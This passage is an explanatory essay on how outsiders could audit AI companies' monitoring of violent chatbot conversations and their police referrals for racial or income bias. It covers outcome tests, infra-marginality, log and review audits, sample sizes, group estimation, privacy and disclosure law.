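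Outsiders can run these tests on agents they set up themselves, but not safely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's referral process. Someone who typed invented threats into ChatGPT might get a visit from the police and would take reviewers' time away from real threats. Each company would instead have to run the invented cases through a separate copy of its monitor.

### Outcome tests

An outcome test compares how often reports about each group prove justified. If the police find real danger behind 60% of reports about one group and 30% of reports about another, the company may be requiring less evidence before it reports people in the second group. The test uses real reports and measures the combined effect of flagging and review.

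It can mislead if one group has more clear-cut cases than the other. Suppose a company refers every user who has at least a 50% chance of being dangerous, and it estimates those chances correctly.

| | Referrals with a 55% chance of danger | Referrals with a 95% chance | Justified referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 63 of 100 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 87 of 100 |

The company applies the same threshold to both groups, but its referrals of A are less often justified, which looks like bias against A. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It arises because an outcome test uses the average of all referrals. A fair comparison would use marginal cases, those that just qualify for referral, which here have a 55% chance of danger in both groups.

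The same problem can hide real bias. If the company sets a lower threshold for group B than for group A, and so refers 40 more people in B who each have a 35% chance of danger, 101 of its 140 referrals in that group are justified. That is 72%, which is still higher than A's 63%.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this probably happens in practice. They studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina using a test they developed, which jointly estimates officers' thresholds and the spread of risk within each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, warn that the earlier test's results are sensitive to the assumed shape of that spread.

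Gaebler and Goel propose a test that combines two comparisons. Applied to referrals, it would find a lower threshold for a group only if the company refers that group's members more often and those referrals prove justified less often. If the groups in the table are the same size, the company refers them equally often, so the test correctly finds no bias. Gaebler and Goel applied their method to 2.8 million police stops in California and found discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

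They prove that the combined test is reliable if one group's share of the people at each risk level only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. Roughly, this means that the decision maker must be able to judge both groups about equally well. A monitor that understands standard English better than African American English might not meet this condition. The combined test may therefore be unreliable when the monitor has a dialect bias, which is one of the main things an auditor would want to find.

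If a company assigned flags to reviewers by rota, auditors could avoid this problem with the method Baron and colleagues used in Michigan. But the auditors would need to know what happened to the people reviewers didn't refer.

### When the police create the outcome

An arrest depends on the police as well as the suspect. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) makes this point about rearrests, which US researchers often use to measure reoffending. Suppose a company refers 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in each are dangerous. In group A, the police arrest 60% of the dangerous people and 10% of the others. In group B, they arrest 40% and 5%. The police therefore arrest 30 people in A and 19 in B, so an audit based on arrests would rate the referrals of A as more accurate, although both sets are equally accurate. Heavier policing of a group can therefore make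 over-reporting of that group look justified.

The same paper cites limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crimes. That is somewhat reassuring about referrals for violence, but many of these concern threats and plans, where police probably have more discretion. A police visit that prevents an attack may also end without an arrest. It would be better to have independent assessors read the full file, including the whole conversation, and judge whether each referral was reasonable. They would still be estimating the danger, and as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues, nobody can measure error rates properly without knowing the truth.

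### Log audits

Companies mostly investigate people they have flagged, so they learn little about dangerous people they missed. A log audit mixes samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and trained readers judge each one without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. The auditor can then estimate f from the harmless conversations that the monitor flagged and s from the dangerous ones.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases. Suppose a group has a million conversations and the monitor flags 1,000. Readers judge 950 of those harmless and 50 dangerous, so the monitor wrongly flags about 0.1% of the group's harmless conversations. The readers then check 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no danger. By a standard rule of thumb, when n checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which is 0.3% here. But 0.3% of the unflagged conversations is about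 3,000, so the monitor could have caught anywhere from under 2% to nearly all of the group's dangerous conversations.

Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. If there are 2,000 of these, and reviewers find five dangerous ones in a random sample of 500, the monitor probably missed about 20 in that group. This method won't find dangerous messages that scored very low, perhaps because the monitor handles their dialect or language badly. To look for those, a company could check whether its monitor had flagged people whom the police arrested for violence without its help, though that sample would again depend on whom the police arrest.

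Auditors can't predict a monitor's errors just from knowing that it learned from biased decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that an algorithm trained on the results of biased police searches can end up with the opposite bias, as long as the results are accurate. For example, if officers search innocent people in one group more often, the algorithm may learn that this group is less likely to be carrying anything illegal. Auditors therefore need to measure a monitor's errors directly. If people check a sample of the text it monitored, at least some of them should know the dialects in it, or they may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

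### Exposure audits

An exposure audit compares the people a system monitors with the whole population. A school could compare hours of monitored activity for pupils from poor and better-off families. A chatbot company could compare how many people in each group use its service and how often they discuss sensitive subjects. Surveys can supply the population figures, but the company's logs are a better record of how much each person uses the service.

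An audit's result depends on whether it measures referrals per user or per resident. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population, 20% of a service's users and 20% of its referrals. Its members are referred at the same rate as other users, but they are about 1.7 times as likely as other residents to be referred. Both figures are correct, but only the per-resident figure reflects the group's higher rate of use.

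*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes a similar problem with redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in minority neighborhoods. Comparing only borrowers from the same neighborhood would show no discrimination, because the lender discriminates by neighborhood. Likewise, an auditor who compares only pupils with equal hours of monitoring would remove the effect of depending on a school laptop.

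These audits are least useful for people who never chose to use the AI. If an institution passes a tenant's or patient's words to an agent, that person may have no account, so the auditor would have to start from the institution's files.

### Review audits

To test h, a company could give the same flags to two randomly chosen sets of reviewers and remove names, locations and other group cues from one set's files. Suppose reviewers forward 12% of Black users' flags with the cues and 8% without them, but 8% of White users' flags either way. The cues would then probably explain the gap between the groups. By the earlier formula, the company would need about 880 flags from Black users in each version to detect the change in their rate.

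Removing every cue is hard. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which race could still be detected in medical notes after redaction. Rewriting a message in standard English would hide the dialect but might soften a threat or make a joke sound serious. The company could instead swap cues, as in a paired test, and ask a speaker of the dialect to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

Reviewers may also behave differently in an audit than in a normal shift. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny OpenAI team can't keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it reads. If that pressure makes reviewers rely more on stereotypes, an audit without it would miss the effect. To test reviewers under normal conditions, a company could mix test cases into the ordinary queue, provided that it kept those cases from reaching the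 police.

### How much 200 referrals can show

OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, which is too few to reveal moderate disparities. If the company refers everyone at the same rate, a group that makes up 13% of users should account for about 26 of 200 referrals, but chance alone could put its share anywhere from about 8% to 18%.

An auditor would need about 340 referrals for an 80% chance of detecting that the company refers the group at 1.5 times the rate of other users. At the current pace, that would take about five months. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover six months, so it could reveal such a disparity if it broke referrals down by group. Detecting a rate only 1.2 times as high would take about 1,900 referrals, or more than two years, and by then the company would probably have changed its models and criteria. Small disparities would be easier to detect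 in flags, which are far more numerous than referrals.

### Working out who belongs to which group

Most of these audits require the auditor to know users' race or income, which AI companies don't usually ask for. US lenders face a similar problem, because the law generally bars them from asking about race except on mortgage applications, so researchers often estimate race from a person's surname and address.

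Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and the rest are White, and that Black Americans are four times as likely as White Americans to live in a particular neighborhood. For a person with that surname who lives there, the odds of being Black rise from 40:60 to 160:60, a probability of about 73%. The auditor can then count ten such people as 7.3 Black people and 2.7 White people in the totals, without assigning a race to any one of them.

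These estimates can confuse race with class, because the method gives Black residents of mostly White, expensive areas a low probability of being Black. This uncertainty is one reason Elzayn and colleagues gave a range, 2.9 to 4.7, for the racial gap in tax audits. Many chatbot accounts also lack a real name or a precise address. Guessing race from dialect would be worse, because, as Tonneau and colleagues note, some Black people don't speak African American English and some people who speak it aren't Black. An audit based on dialect would leave out Black users who write in standard English.

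Income is somewhat easier to estimate, because an auditor can use a neighborhood's average or, in schools, eligibility for free meals. A company could also ask a random sample of users about their race and income. But people who distrust the police might be the least willing to answer, and they may differ from other users in how often the monitor flags them.

Each of these methods creates a privacy risk. A file that links people's estimated race to suspicions of violence would be dangerous if it leaked, and a government could demand it. An outside auditor could hold the demographic data separately, return only totals to the company and then delete the links to individuals. Even then, if only 26 referrals concern a group, breaking the total down by country and outcome might identify some of the people referred.

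Log audits intrude most on people who have done nothing to attract attention, since strangers read their private conversations. Paired tests with invented cases don't expose anyone's conversations, so it makes sense to run them first and use logs only for questions auditors can't answer with invented cases.

### What companies should disclose

Companies already publish counts for related activities. OpenAI's report on government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 counts the requests received, the disclosures made and the accounts affected. OpenAI disclosed account data other than messages in response to 146 requests, which covered 307 accounts. The number of police referrals could likewise differ from the number of people referred, so a company should publish both.

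A transparency report that helped outsiders detect unequal reporting would include:

- the number of people monitored, flagged, escalated and referred, by country and type of danger
- what happened after each referral, including how often the police found no danger
- estimated rates of false alarms and missed cases, with the size of the samples behind them
- differences between groups at each stage, with margins of error and the method used to estimate group membership
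- any changes to the models or referral criteria during the period

Outside auditors would also need access to a test copy of the monitor and to some of the logs, under strict privacy rules. They would have to repeat their tests, because companies can update a model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not confirm exactly which versions of two commercial models they had tested.

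No law appears to require AI companies to publish police referrals by race or income. The closest requirements cover hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, one of the standards behind *AgentFairBench*, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary with results by race and sex. US federal hiring guidelines treat a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

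If lawmakers adapted the four-fifths rule to AI-initiated reports, a useful version would have to compare the rates at which a company refers people in each group, rather than the rates at which it leaves them alone. Suppose a company refers two in 10,000 people in one group and one in 10,000 in another. It leaves alone 99.98% of the first group and 99.99% of the second. Those shares easily pass the four-fifths test, even though people in the first group are twice as likely to be referred.

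European law comes closer to providing the error rates and data access these audits need. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but not error rates by race or income. It also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, and allows them to process data on race for this purpose under strict conditions. But a company's own monitor for violent conversations may not count as high-risk. In Canada, Bill C-34 would make companies disclose how often they alert the police.
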